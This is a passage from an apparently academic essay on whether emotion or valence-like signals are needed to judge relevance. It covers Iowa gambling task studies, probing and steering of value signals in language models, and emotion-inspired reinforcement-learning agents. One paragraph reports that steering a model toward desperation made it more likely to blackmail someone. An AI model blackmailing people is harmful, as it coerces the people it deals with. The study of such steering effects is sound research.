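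Some people also learn the game without sweating more before bad choices. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into thirds by how well they played a modified version of the game, and only the best third reacted more before bad choices. The middle third learned the game without this reaction. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and, after every ten cards, asked players what they knew. According to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, these players did well and had usually begun to understand the decks by about the 20th card, but their skin conductance before a choice never differed between good and bad decks. That second paper used a different game, in which the payoffs changed over time, and several of its tests also failed to support the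 theory.

In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 20 studies of 1,364 healthy people in two meta-analyses. Across 15 studies, the correlation between sweating before a choice and playing well was 0.22, so differences in sweating would account for about 5% of the differences in performance. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was only 0.10 on the same scale. Both effects support the theory, but they are small, and Simonovic and colleagues think journals were probably less likely to publish studies that found no effect. A signal this weak could contribute to good choices, but it seems unlikely that healthy people depend on it.

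Healthy people also don't play as well as the theory suggests. Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data and found that students who got the original questions took an average of 27 cards from deck B, close to the 31 they took from deck C and the 28 from deck D, but only 14 from deck A. Decks A and B lose the same amount overall, but deck A loses more often, so these students were avoiding frequent losses more than bad totals. If they had somatic markers, the markers didn't keep them away from deck B.

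### The order of the cards

In the Iowa gambling task, the $1,250 loss in deck B doesn't come until the ninth card, so a player who starts with that deck first wins $800. To play well, the player has to give up a deck they have learned to like. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are bad at it even in simple tasks with no money and only two patterns on a screen. They can say that the rule has changed and still respond as before.

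Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested whether a problem with reversal explains the patients' poor gambling. They kept the same cards but reordered them so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. Patients with damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes also did badly in the original game, but a problem with reversal did not explain their results.

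This result is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of the game. The reordered decks have the same wins, losses and long-run totals as the original ones, so if patients needed somatic markers to tell good decks from bad ones under uncertainty, they should have failed here too. They didn't, which shows that they can learn what a deck is worth if they don't have to unlearn something first.

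Bechara and colleagues reply that giving up a deck requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also note that many of these patients do very well at a card-sorting test that requires them to change rules, and that the patients do leave a bad deck after losing but go back to it sooner and more often than other people. Bechara and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis of the patients' choices by the psychologist Julie Stout, who concluded that the latest result influenced the patients too much and earlier results too little.

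To see how that could happen, suppose a player keeps a running estimate of what a card from deck B is worth. The estimate starts at 0, and after each card the player moves it part of the way towards the latest result.

- A player who moves it a tenth of the way each time has an estimate of about −$64 after the big loss. It takes 12 more winning cards before the deck looks better than a steady $50, and another big loss will usually come first.
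- A player who moves it half the way drops to about −$525, a much stronger reaction. But only four winning cards are needed to make the deck look better than $50 again.

The second player reacts more strongly to the loss and recovers sooner, rather like the patients. The players differ only in one number in a learning rule. If the first player's slower forgetting counted as a somatic marker, so would any value signal that fades slowly, and the theory would no longer be about emotion in particular.

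Other experiments, reviewed in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007), suggest that the damage affects how people compare values more generally. Offered either a sure $10 or a one-in-four chance of $100, many healthy people take the $10, although the gamble is worth $25 on average. Patients with ventromedial damage are less averse to risk, and in some experiments they end up with more money as a result. In another experiment, patients who lost a gamble were as disappointed as anyone else. But when they learned that the gamble they had turned down would have won, they felt no worse, whereas healthy people felt regret. The patients could still feel bad about a loss, but they didn't compare it with the result they would have had from the other gamble.

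Fellows suggests that the patients' underlying problem may just be that they have become worse at comparing the value of options. That fits the man who couldn't choose between two dates at least as well as a loss of feeling does. It also fits the patient Sutskever described, who took hours to choose his socks.

### People whose bodies can't respond

A more direct test of somatic markers is to study people whose brains are largely intact but get less information from their bodies. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control functions such as sweating stop working properly. In a 2004 study by Heims and colleagues, six patients with this condition chose the good decks in the gambling game more often than a healthy comparison group. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which block most feeling from the body below, played as well as people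 without such injuries.

There is little evidence on the other side. Dunn and colleagues mention 20 people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord who did slightly worse than healthy people, but only conference abstracts had reported that result. In one experiment, electrically stimulating epilepsy patients' vagus nerves, which carry signals from the internal organs to the brain, changed how their choices developed during the game but made no overall difference.

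Defenders of the theory reply that some bodily signals still reach the brain, for instance from the muscles of the face or through hormones. They also argue that the brain can simulate a bodily reaction through Damasio's "as if" loop, and that people who have lived with an injury for years may have learned to rely on it. This second argument is harder to apply to autonomic failure, because scans of 15 patients with that condition showed less tissue in two brain areas that represent the state of the body, so the loop should have been impaired too.

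Both answers could be right, but together they make the theory compatible with nearly any result, because no patient has lost both every signal from the body and the ability to simulate one. Dunn and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the theory in such a case. The patients do show that people can choose well in this game without the usual sweating or a racing heart. This is evidence against the view that a machine must have bodily reactions to choose well, but not against the enactivist view, because a person with a spinal injury is still alive and still has needs.

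### What draws attention

Experiments on attention resemble the problem of picking out one fact among thousands more closely than choosing among four decks does. In one common kind, words appear one at a time, about ten a second, and the viewer has to report the two green ones. People usually miss the second green word if it comes soon after the first. They miss it less often if it is an upsetting word, so emotional meaning helps people notice things.

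Adam Anderson and Elizabeth Phelps (2001) gave this task to people with damage to the amygdala. A patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides and patients with damage on the left side got no such benefit from upsetting words, though they all understood that the words were unpleasant. This is some of the best evidence that the brain's emotional systems affect what people notice, and not only what they choose. But in 2011 Dominik Bach and colleagues tested two other patients with severe amygdala damage on both sides and found the normal advantage for upsetting words. Other parts of the brain can apparently produce this advantage, at least in people who have had many years to adapt.

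The experiment also concerns words that are upsetting regardless of what the viewer is trying to do. A good judge of relevance has to notice dull things too, such as the one page in a contract that contradicts the others. So it matters whether something that is neither frightening nor pleasant can attract attention because of what a person has learned about it.

Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis showed in *Value-driven attentional capture* (2011) that a colour once linked to reward can draw attention even when it is irrelevant to the task. Their volunteers first searched for red or green circles among circles of other colours. Finding one of the two colours usually earned a few cents more than finding the other. The volunteers then had to find the one shape that differed from the rest, such as a diamond among circles. Colour no longer mattered or earned anything, but they took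 longer to find the odd shape when one of the other shapes had the colour that used to pay more, even though that colour was no brighter than the others.

With only five cents at stake, it seems unlikely that a red circle gave anyone pleasure. Anderson and colleagues didn't measure pleasure, however, so someone who defends the role of emotion could suppose that people felt it faintly. The role of money is also in some doubt. Sha and Jiang (2016) found that colours people had searched for earlier could slow them down later, even when nobody had paid them. If practice alone has this effect, part of what looks like learned value may be habit.

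The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has stronger evidence that pleasure isn't needed. He separates "wanting", the pull of a reward and of the things that signal it, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses this as a measure of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all of the brain chemical dopamine will starve in front of food, but they lick their lips as usual if someone puts sugar in their mouths. Rats with raised dopamine work harder for sugar and pay more attention to signals of it, without seeming to like it any more.

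In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats hated it and kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, they went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in this state. They had never enjoyed the salt, so their new need for it, rather than any memory of pleasure, had made the lever attractive and worth noticing.

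These results suggest that learned value can direct attention without pleasure, but not that it can do so without any affect. The rats' need for salt came from their bodies, and craving it may well feel bad. The results fit better with the view that a value signal is enough to make something stand out than with the view that the thing must seem pleasant or unpleasant. However, they come from animals that have both value signals and pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

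Value-driven capture is also a mistake, because the volunteers looked at a colour that used to matter when the task now depended on shape. A value signal that draws attention to whatever was rewarded before has the same weakness as the fixed tags in Ransom's argument. The rats did better because their interest in the lever changed with their condition.

### Noticing, ranking and acting

Megill and Cogburn interpreted patients like Elliot as suffering from the frame problem. If so, their main difficulty should be noticing what matters, but the evidence for that is weak. Elliot could think of sensible options, patients can describe the bad decks, and the man choosing between two dates considered the right things. None of them got stuck listing irrelevant facts, as the robot R2D1 did. The best evidence of a problem with noticing is that Elliot spent a day reading one document. But his mistake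 there was about which task to do, which is the between-context problem, and Ransom thinks emotion has no bearing on that. A single anecdote can't settle whether Ransom is right, and neither can results from the gambling game, because the task never changes.

There is much better evidence that the patients have trouble with ranking. They are slow to lower their opinion of a deck of cards that used to pay, they don't compare what they got with what they missed, and they can't choose between two appointment dates that are almost equally good. To an observer, this can look like trouble judging what is relevant, because someone who can't tell which considerations matter most has no reason to stop considering them.

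Acting is harder to separate from ranking. A patient who says that deck B is bad and then takes a card from it may be ranking the decks correctly but failing to act on that ranking. Or the patient's words may come from one process and the ranking that guides the choice of card from another. Healthy people also take cards from decks they know to be bad, sometimes to see what will happen. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by having patients tell someone else which cards to take. If the patients then played well, the problem would lie in acting.

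People's ordinary decisions therefore depend on a brain system that compares values and keeps them up to date, and knowledge and intelligence don't make up for its loss. Emotion is probably part of how that system works. But the damage affects both emotion and the comparison of values, so studying these patients can't show which one people need to make decisions. The studies of patients with autonomic failure, rats and reordered decks all suggest that people need the comparison.

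Much less follows for machines, which may not need to do the job the way human brains do. In the gambling game, for example, the player who moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each result is just following a rule with one number in it. A program that followed this rule and tried each deck often enough could learn to avoid deck B without sweating, feeling or simulating a body. If its programmer set the number too high, the program would keep going back to the bad deck, and lowering the number would fix this.

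That program doesn't have to judge relevance, because the game already determines what is relevant. The patients therefore don't prove that a score alone would be enough in an open world. But their cases do make it harder to argue from human brain damage that a machine needs emotion, because a machine can have the ability they have most clearly lost without having emotion.

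## Whether language models have valence-like states and use them

Researchers can change one internal signal in a language model and leave the rest of the network alone. This lets them investigate whether the model contains anything like a value signal or valence, and whether its choices depend on it. The method is much more precise than studying brain damage, which can't separate the effects of emotion from those of comparing values.

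### Reading, pushing and removing a signal

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network changes a little. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and look for a direction in that space that corresponds to something of interest, such as how well a task is going. Researchers then use three methods:

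- **Probing.** They train a simple model, called a probe, to read a quantity from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
- **Steering.** They add some amount of the direction to the activations while the model is running and see how its behaviour changes.
- **Ablation.** They remove the direction, so that the activations no longer vary along it, and see what the model can still do.

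Suppose a token has only two activations, 2 and 1, and the direction for value is (0.6, 0.8). The probe reads 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering by 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), which gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5. Ablation instead subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activations, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a reading of 0.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the hand doesn't use the child's age for anything. Successful steering shows that the direction can change behaviour, but the model may not normally rely on it. Testing claims about what an agent *must* have requires ablation, because only ablation tests whether the model needs the signal.

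### A signal for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something like a value function in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This would be a signal that estimates, partway through a task, whether the current approach will succeed.

To find it, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The player learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1, and eventually works out the rule. In the next paragraph, the player uses a dash on purpose. The words before the dash don't yet satisfy the rule, and from the dash onwards the paragraph does. Jiang and colleagues ran the conversations through Qwen and calculated:

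value axis = average of (mean activations after the rule is satisfied − mean activations before)

The 50 rules ranged from punctuation to mentioning a gemstone, so averaging over them should cancel most of what is peculiar to any one rule. On 25 new rules, when one token was chosen at random from before the rule was satisfied and another from after, the axis gave the second token a higher reading more than 95% of the time. But tokens from after the rule was satisfied also come later in their paragraph, so some of this accuracy could reflect position. The results on other tasks are more convincing.

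Qwen attempted 455 competition mathematics problems ten times each. Its position on the axis was lower in attempts where it wrote words such as "Wait" or "Actually", and fell sharply just before those words. Steering it up the axis made this backtracking less common, and steering it down made it more common. Steering also changed how often the model predicted that an unfinished attempt would reach the right answer.

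The axis therefore seems to act partly as an interrupt. When things seem to be going badly, the model stops and tries something else. This helps it decide when to reconsider, but not what to consider. The signal is also weaker where reconsidering would be most useful. It separated correct code well from code with shuffled lines, but less well from code with a logical bug.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the axis also represents how good an option is. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. The copies then picked it 88% of the time, up from 27%. When the word appeared in the model's own answer, it scored higher on the axis than the other options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. When the word appeared in the user's list, the figure hardly changed. Steering one of the listed options upwards in the original model didn't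 make the model pick it more often.

A second direction did affect the choice. To find it, Jiang and colleagues compared the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule with the next one, which follows the first +1. Steering an option along this "boundary" axis made Qwen pick it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Qwen therefore seems to have one signal for how its own work is going and another for how good something is. A robot needs both kinds. It could use the first to decide when to stop pulling the wagon and the second to choose among the alternatives.

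As a side effect of training on the words, the copies wrote fewer comments and shorter code when a programming task required them to name things after their preferred word. They did the same when steered upwards. A word that earlier training had rewarded apparently made them more confident about code that had nothing to do with it. Similarly, a colour that used to earn people money distracts them when they search for shapes.

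### A signal that ranks options

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to do. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, stories and harmful requests. They calculated the task scores that best explained the choices, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's score from the model's activations after reading the task. They call the direction that the probe found the preference vector.

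On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlation was still 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen when Gilg and colleagues tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training.

A probe could do this well just by detecting harmful requests, without detecting any preference. To rule this out, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and told Gemma to play a cruel character. By default, the probe scored harmless replies 4.52 points above harmful ones, but with the cruel character it scored harmful replies 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes the meaning of text, kept scoring the harmless replies higher. Telling either chat model that it adored cheese also raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and this closely matched the change in the model's choices. The signal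 therefore varies with the model's current goals, as a signal of relevance to action must.

Steering had a large effect on Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push for it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the end points are exploratory, but this choice could hardly have produced such a large swing.

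The same method failed in Qwen. The probe read Qwen's preferences slightly more accurately than Gemma's, but steering changed Qwen's choices by at most 0.06, and making the steering up to 40 times as strong didn't help much. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may weaken this kind of steering. Still, the result shows that researchers can read a preference accurately without being able to control it.

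The ablation result matters most for whether models need such a signal. The preference vector could be used to shift Gemma's choices in either direction, but when Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token, the model made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs.

Removing a random direction instead changed more choices, with agreement falling to between 75% and 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma spreads its choice over many directions and that removing a random one damages some of them. This explanation isn't fully satisfying, because a random direction in a space of 5,376 dimensions should overlap very little with any particular one. Still, the result suggests that removing a single direction is a strong enough intervention to change choices.

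But Gemma may have other copies of the signal. After removing the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues trained a new probe on what was left, and it predicted choices on familiar topics almost as well as the first. So the removal shows that Gemma can choose without that vector, but not that it can choose without any value signal. Gilg and colleagues say a better test would remove several directions together.

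### Finding the better action and not taking it

A model can also represent value and fail to act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three models in two environments. In one, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid. It sees only the neighbouring cells but has notes of what it has already seen. In the other, it shops on a simulated website for a product that matches a description. Agents often got stuck in loops. The smaller Qwen model moved back and forth between the same cells in 81% of its attempts at the grid.

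Luo and colleagues trained probes to read how good each available action was. In the grid, this depended on the shortest route to the goal on the map so far. In the shop, they let the model carry on 40 times after clicking on a product and averaged the final scores. They then compared the probe's favourite action with the one the agent chose:

| Environment | Model | Agent chose well | Agent chose badly, probe found the better action | Both were wrong |
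|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

When an agent made a mistake, the probe found the better move at least 95% of the time in the grid and roughly 80% to 90% of the time in the shop. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation, where the policy is the agent's way of choosing actions.

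The probe's success doesn't quite show that the agents "knew" the better action. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on the right answers, so it may combine information that the agent never combines. But a linear probe can't plan a route, and this one also did well when the agent had to detour around an obstacle, where a rule based on straight-line progress gives the wrong answer. The agent must therefore have done much of the comparison between moves itself.

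These agents resemble the patients who can say which decks are bad and still take cards from them. The main difference is that the patients put their knowledge into words. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three closer parallels from another grid. In each, GPT-OSS-20B correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved in that direction anyway.

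Okcu and colleagues also measured how much value the agent lost by not choosing the best action according to its own apparent beliefs and preferences. The average loss fell from 0.467 when they made it act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The agent was no surer of where it was after reasoning, when a probe could identify its exact position only 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%. Reasoning seems to have helped the agent act on the beliefs and preferences it had. However, Okcu and colleagues had to infer those preferences from its behaviour, and their model of them predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

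Someone who thinks agents need valence could argue that these agents lack the push to act that an unpleasant state provides. Luo and colleagues did find that shifting activations along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect. They got better results by measuring how activations change when the values of actions really differ, for instance because a cell on the map is blocked instead of free, and then shifting activations in the same way.

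When Luo and colleagues used the probe to choose the better action and this second method to push the agent towards it, the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%. The larger Qwen model's average score in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the gain in the grid may come from a rule that replaced moves into known obstacles with valid ones. Even so, the results suggest that a value signal must be connected to action, not merely present. Luo and colleagues made this connection by calculating a change to some numbers, which is much less than valence.

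### Whether any of these signals is valence

Williams assesses three studies that claim to have found functional versions of pleasure, welfare or emotion. Each looked for a different kind of signal:

- **Experienced utility.** Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, gave models pairs of conversations, written as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They calculated a score for each conversation from the answers. A probe could predict the answers from the model's activations nearly as well as the scores could.
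- **A functional welfare axis.** Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models in a text maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. They then compared activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering towards the punished side produced gloomier answers, less confidence, more refusals and long loops of self-doubt.
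- **Emotion-concept vectors.** Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and found a direction for each. The main way in which these directions differed matched human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

All three signals meet Williams's minimal conditions, since they have a sign and a strength and respond to events without anyone having to ask the model how it feels. Desires and beliefs could do that too, so more depends on Williams's more demanding conditions, and on these the evidence is much thinner:

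| Condition | Experienced utility | Welfare axis | Emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the agent to seek more or less of something | Some evidence, without steering | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Moves the agent to change the state itself | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Compares unlike options on one scale | Some evidence | Weak evidence | Little evidence |
| Belongs to the agent itself | Untested | Untested | Evidence against |
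| Affects attention, memory and judgment | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The best evidence on motivation comes from Ren and colleagues. They gave models a way to end a conversation, and the models tended to use it more in conversations with low scores. Williams points out that models may have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could make them both end a conversation and report that it made them sad, without any state like displeasure. Ren and colleagues also didn't test whether steering the models along the probe's direction would by itself make them end a conversation.

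The welfare axis seems to track success more than pleasure. Han and colleagues found it by comparing the ends of paths through the maze, and they don't report separate values for the options at each step. Williams observes that people can become more anxious as they approach a goal, and that a sudden pain or pleasant smell may have nothing to do with any goal. The value axis has the same limitation, because it tracks whether the model is likely to succeed.

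A reader of Andy Han's summary objected more generally that one can steer a model until it satisfies any chosen measure of welfare. This would be a serious problem if Han and colleagues had found the axis by looking for directions that produce gloomy answers. But they found it using a maze with neutral emojis, and it then affected confidence and refusals on unrelated tasks. The axis therefore isn't merely a product of the measures, though this doesn't show that it tracks valence.

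In the study of emotion vectors, steering towards either happiness or sadness made the model less likely to blackmail someone, while steering towards desperation made it more likely. Sadness and desperation are both unpleasant, so the emotion's pleasantness can't explain the effect. The model also used the same vectors for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. Williams thinks the vectors may be closer to beliefs about someone's emotions than to emotions.

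The preference vector does better as a common scale, and Williams considers it the strongest evidence so far that a language model uses one. But a common scale is only a weak sign of valence, and the preference vector also follows whichever character the model is playing. In Gemma, the direction that Gilg and colleagues found in the default assistant also steered six other characters. In a version of Qwen they had trained to be a sadist, a probe taken from the default assistant predicted almost nothing.

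Whether a model has fear or only represents the fear of the character it is playing may make little difference to what it judges relevant. In either case, it checks for a bomb if the character would. The difference matters more when the character changes, because what the model treats as important may then change too.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic than Williams about measuring such states and proposes three tests. Different measures of the state should agree, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A model trained to be in a better or worse state should also differ from the original model when both continue the same conversation. Without this last test, a model might seem unhappy only because it was continuing its own gloomy text. The tests would help to show that a state is real and general, but they don't settle whether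 it is valence, because a plain value signal could pass all three.

### What prediction alone produces

If prediction training produces a value signal by itself, a model should have one before any reward training. Han and colleagues report that the welfare axis existed before the maze training, which only made use of it. However, the model in Williams's account of the study is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and the axis could have come from that training.

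Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen's readings on the value axis before it answered were higher for precise requests, such as extracting a figure from a text, and lower for politically sensitive ones. The model trained only on prediction showed no such pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues found that further training strengthened the response of emotion directions for brooding and weakened it for playfulness. Later training therefore affects what these signals respond to, but Jiang and colleagues didn't determine which stage produced the value axis, and nobody has yet shown where the ability to evaluate comes from.

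### Attention is the missing test

Attention bears most directly on relevance, but none of the three studies that Williams assesses tested whether its signal affects attention. The studies of the value axis and the preference vector did not test this either. Jiang and colleagues showed that a signal can make a model reconsider, and Gilg and colleagues showed that a signal can change what a model chooses. But Gilg's models always chose between two given tasks, and the agents in the grid had only four moves. Like the gambling game with its four decks, these experiments mostly test how agents rank options that someone else has already picked out.

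*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the emotion vectors with what is known about emotion in living things. It concludes that the vectors change the model's output but, unlike emotions in animals, don't reorganise its attention, decision speed or motivation. But if Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure effects on attention, their results can't show that there were none.

Such effects are well documented in people and animals. Frightened or depressed people pay more attention to new or negative things, and strong pain makes it harder to tell a high tone from a low one. Researchers could look for the effect on attention by giving a model a long report that contains one dull but important warning. They could steer the model along the value axis, the welfare axis or the direction for fear, and record how much weight its attention heads give the warning and whether its answer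 uses it. The report should also contain an alarming sentence irrelevant to the task, because steering might simply make the model attend to anything alarming. Only a shift towards the warning would show that the signal improves relevance judgment.

Williams proposes several tests. In one, the model presses buttons that steer it along a candidate direction for valence, without knowing what they do. If the direction works like pleasure and pain, the model should come to prefer the buttons that push it to the positive side. In another, researchers steer the model toward the positive or negative side and see whether it interprets ambiguous situations more hopefully or more gloomily. Williams recognises that a model could pass the second test by playing someone in a bad mood, so a strong case would need more than one of these results.

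### How to test whether the signal is necessary

All these tests show what a signal can do. To find out whether an agent needs the signal, researchers would have to remove it. Williams suggests removing a candidate signal when a model gets feedback and checking whether the model still learns from that feedback. A similar experiment could test whether a model needs the signal to judge what is relevant.

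Suppose an agent manages someone's email. It can see only the subject lines of 200 messages, and it may open ten. Its task is to plan a trip in some runs and to prepare a tax return in others. A message about a cancelled train matters only for the trip, so the agent can't succeed by learning which messages are important in general. Halfway through some runs, a neighbour writes that water is coming through the ceiling, which tests whether the agent notices that it should drop the task.

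The researchers would measure how many of the relevant messages the agent opens. Separately, they would hand it those messages and see whether it can finish the task. The second measure requires reading, memory and planning, but much less relevance judgment. The following figures are invented, to show how the results could separate the possibilities:

| Condition | Opens the relevant messages | Finishes the task when given them |
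|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90% | 95% |
| Signal removed, and relevance judgment depends on it | 40% | 93% |
| Signal removed, and relevance judgment doesn't depend on it | 88% | 94% |
| Removal damages the model generally | 40% | 45% |

Gilg and colleagues' result shows that removing one direction may not be enough. The researchers would have to keep training new probes and removing the directions these found until no probe could predict an option's value. As a control, they should also remove the same number of other directions, chosen to disturb the model's ordinary text prediction by about the same amount. They would also need to check that the agent could still state its goal, because an agent that had forgotten about the trip would open the wrong messages too.

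A result like the one in the second row would support the claim that this agent needs a value signal. It would support the claim about functional valence only if the signal also met Williams's more demanding conditions. A result like the one in the third row would count against both claims, unless the agent still had a signal that linear probes can't detect.

The agent's written reasoning could also hide the effect. If the agent writes "the train message looks important", it can read that judgment back later, even after researchers have removed the internal signal. Okcu and colleagues found that changing an agent's reasoning text could redirect its action, while the changes they tried to its activations had limited effect. Researchers should therefore run the experiment both with and without written reasoning. They should also use a model that is already good at finding what matters. Most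 of the models in these studies are small or old, and if a model already opens the wrong messages, removing the signal can't make its judgment of relevance much worse.

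## Whether adding affect-like signals improves artificial agents

Since the 1990s, engineers have added signals resembling fear or hunger to artificial agents and checked whether the agents perform better. They often do, but the improvement is hard to interpret because a new signal usually brings new information. Suppose a robot has a fear level that rises when its microphone picks up a ticking bomb. It will survive longer than a robot with no microphone, but so would a robot with a plain ticking detector. An experiment would show that affect helps only if the robot with the fear level outperformed one that got the same information from a signal not modeled on affect.

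### Where the signal enters

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers on agents that learn from reward. They sorted the designs by what the emotion changes:

| Where the emotion enters | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward | Food earns a reward only if the agent's energy is low |
| State, or what the agent takes its situation to be | A social robot called Maggie learned separate values for its actions when it was afraid |
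| Learning settings | Surprise lowers the learning rate, and fear makes later rewards count for less |
| Choice of action | High frustration makes the agent switch to a different behaviour |

In some other designs, the emotion did not affect what the agent learned or did, though it could show a human user how the agent was doing.

Agents with emotions often earned more reward, learned faster or switched between goals better than agents without them. But each team had built its own test, usually a small simulated world, and Moerland and colleagues found no team that had reproduced another's. They also point out that two of the emotional agents had information that the agents they were compared with lacked. One had a signal for "motivational relevance", defined as 1 / (1 + estimated distance to the goal), which rises from 0.25 at three steps from the goal to 0.5 at one step. An agent with this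 signal can tell that it is getting closer, so it should do better than an agent without it, whatever the signal is called.

We can also learn little from the names of the emotions, because different teams computed the same emotion differently. Fear, for example, was based on pain, on low energy far from home, or on the worst value the agent had ever recorded for a situation. One team avoided this problem in a 2015 navigation robot by training two internal signals purely for their usefulness and naming them only afterwards. The signal they named "happy" responded to progress and made the robot speed up, while the one they named "fear" responded to pain and novelty and made it slow down.

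### A reward that differs from the designer's goal

Designers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a different reward could produce more of what the designer wants. They looked for the reward *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)], where *h* is everything that happens to an agent that learns from *r*, and *F* measures how well *h* serves the designer.

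In one test, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid divided into three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same cell. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world and uses it to plan, but the model doesn't track which corridors the bird has just checked. Once the bird has found a worm in a place, the model keeps predicting worms there. When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

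Singh and colleagues then added a bonus for doing things the bird hadn't done recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/*c*

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for an action it last took there one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took there ten steps ago. The best reward they found gave the bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. An action the bird hadn't taken there for ten steps therefore earned about six times as much as eating did in itself. With this reward the bird ate 408.7 worms.

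The bonus works rather like boredom or curiosity. It makes an unchecked corridor worth visiting even though the bird's model predicts nothing there. But it is only a formula applied to a step count, so the result is evidence that a value signal helps, not that the signal has to resemble an emotion.

A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked might not need the bonus. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, included such an agent in a longer version of the test, with 200,000 steps:

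| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Best reward with the bonus | 745 |
| Memory of checked corridors, no bonus | 1,153 |

The bird with a memory ate about 55% more than the bird with the bonus. In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The bonus helped when planning was fairly shallow, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. When the bird could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the bonus gave no benefit.

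So the bonus made up for something the agent lacked, and such signals may matter less as agents get better at remembering and planning. Defenders of such signals can answer that agents will always lack something, because none can remember or foresee everything in an open world. That is a good reason to expect some extra signal to remain useful, but the most useful one may look nothing like a human emotion.

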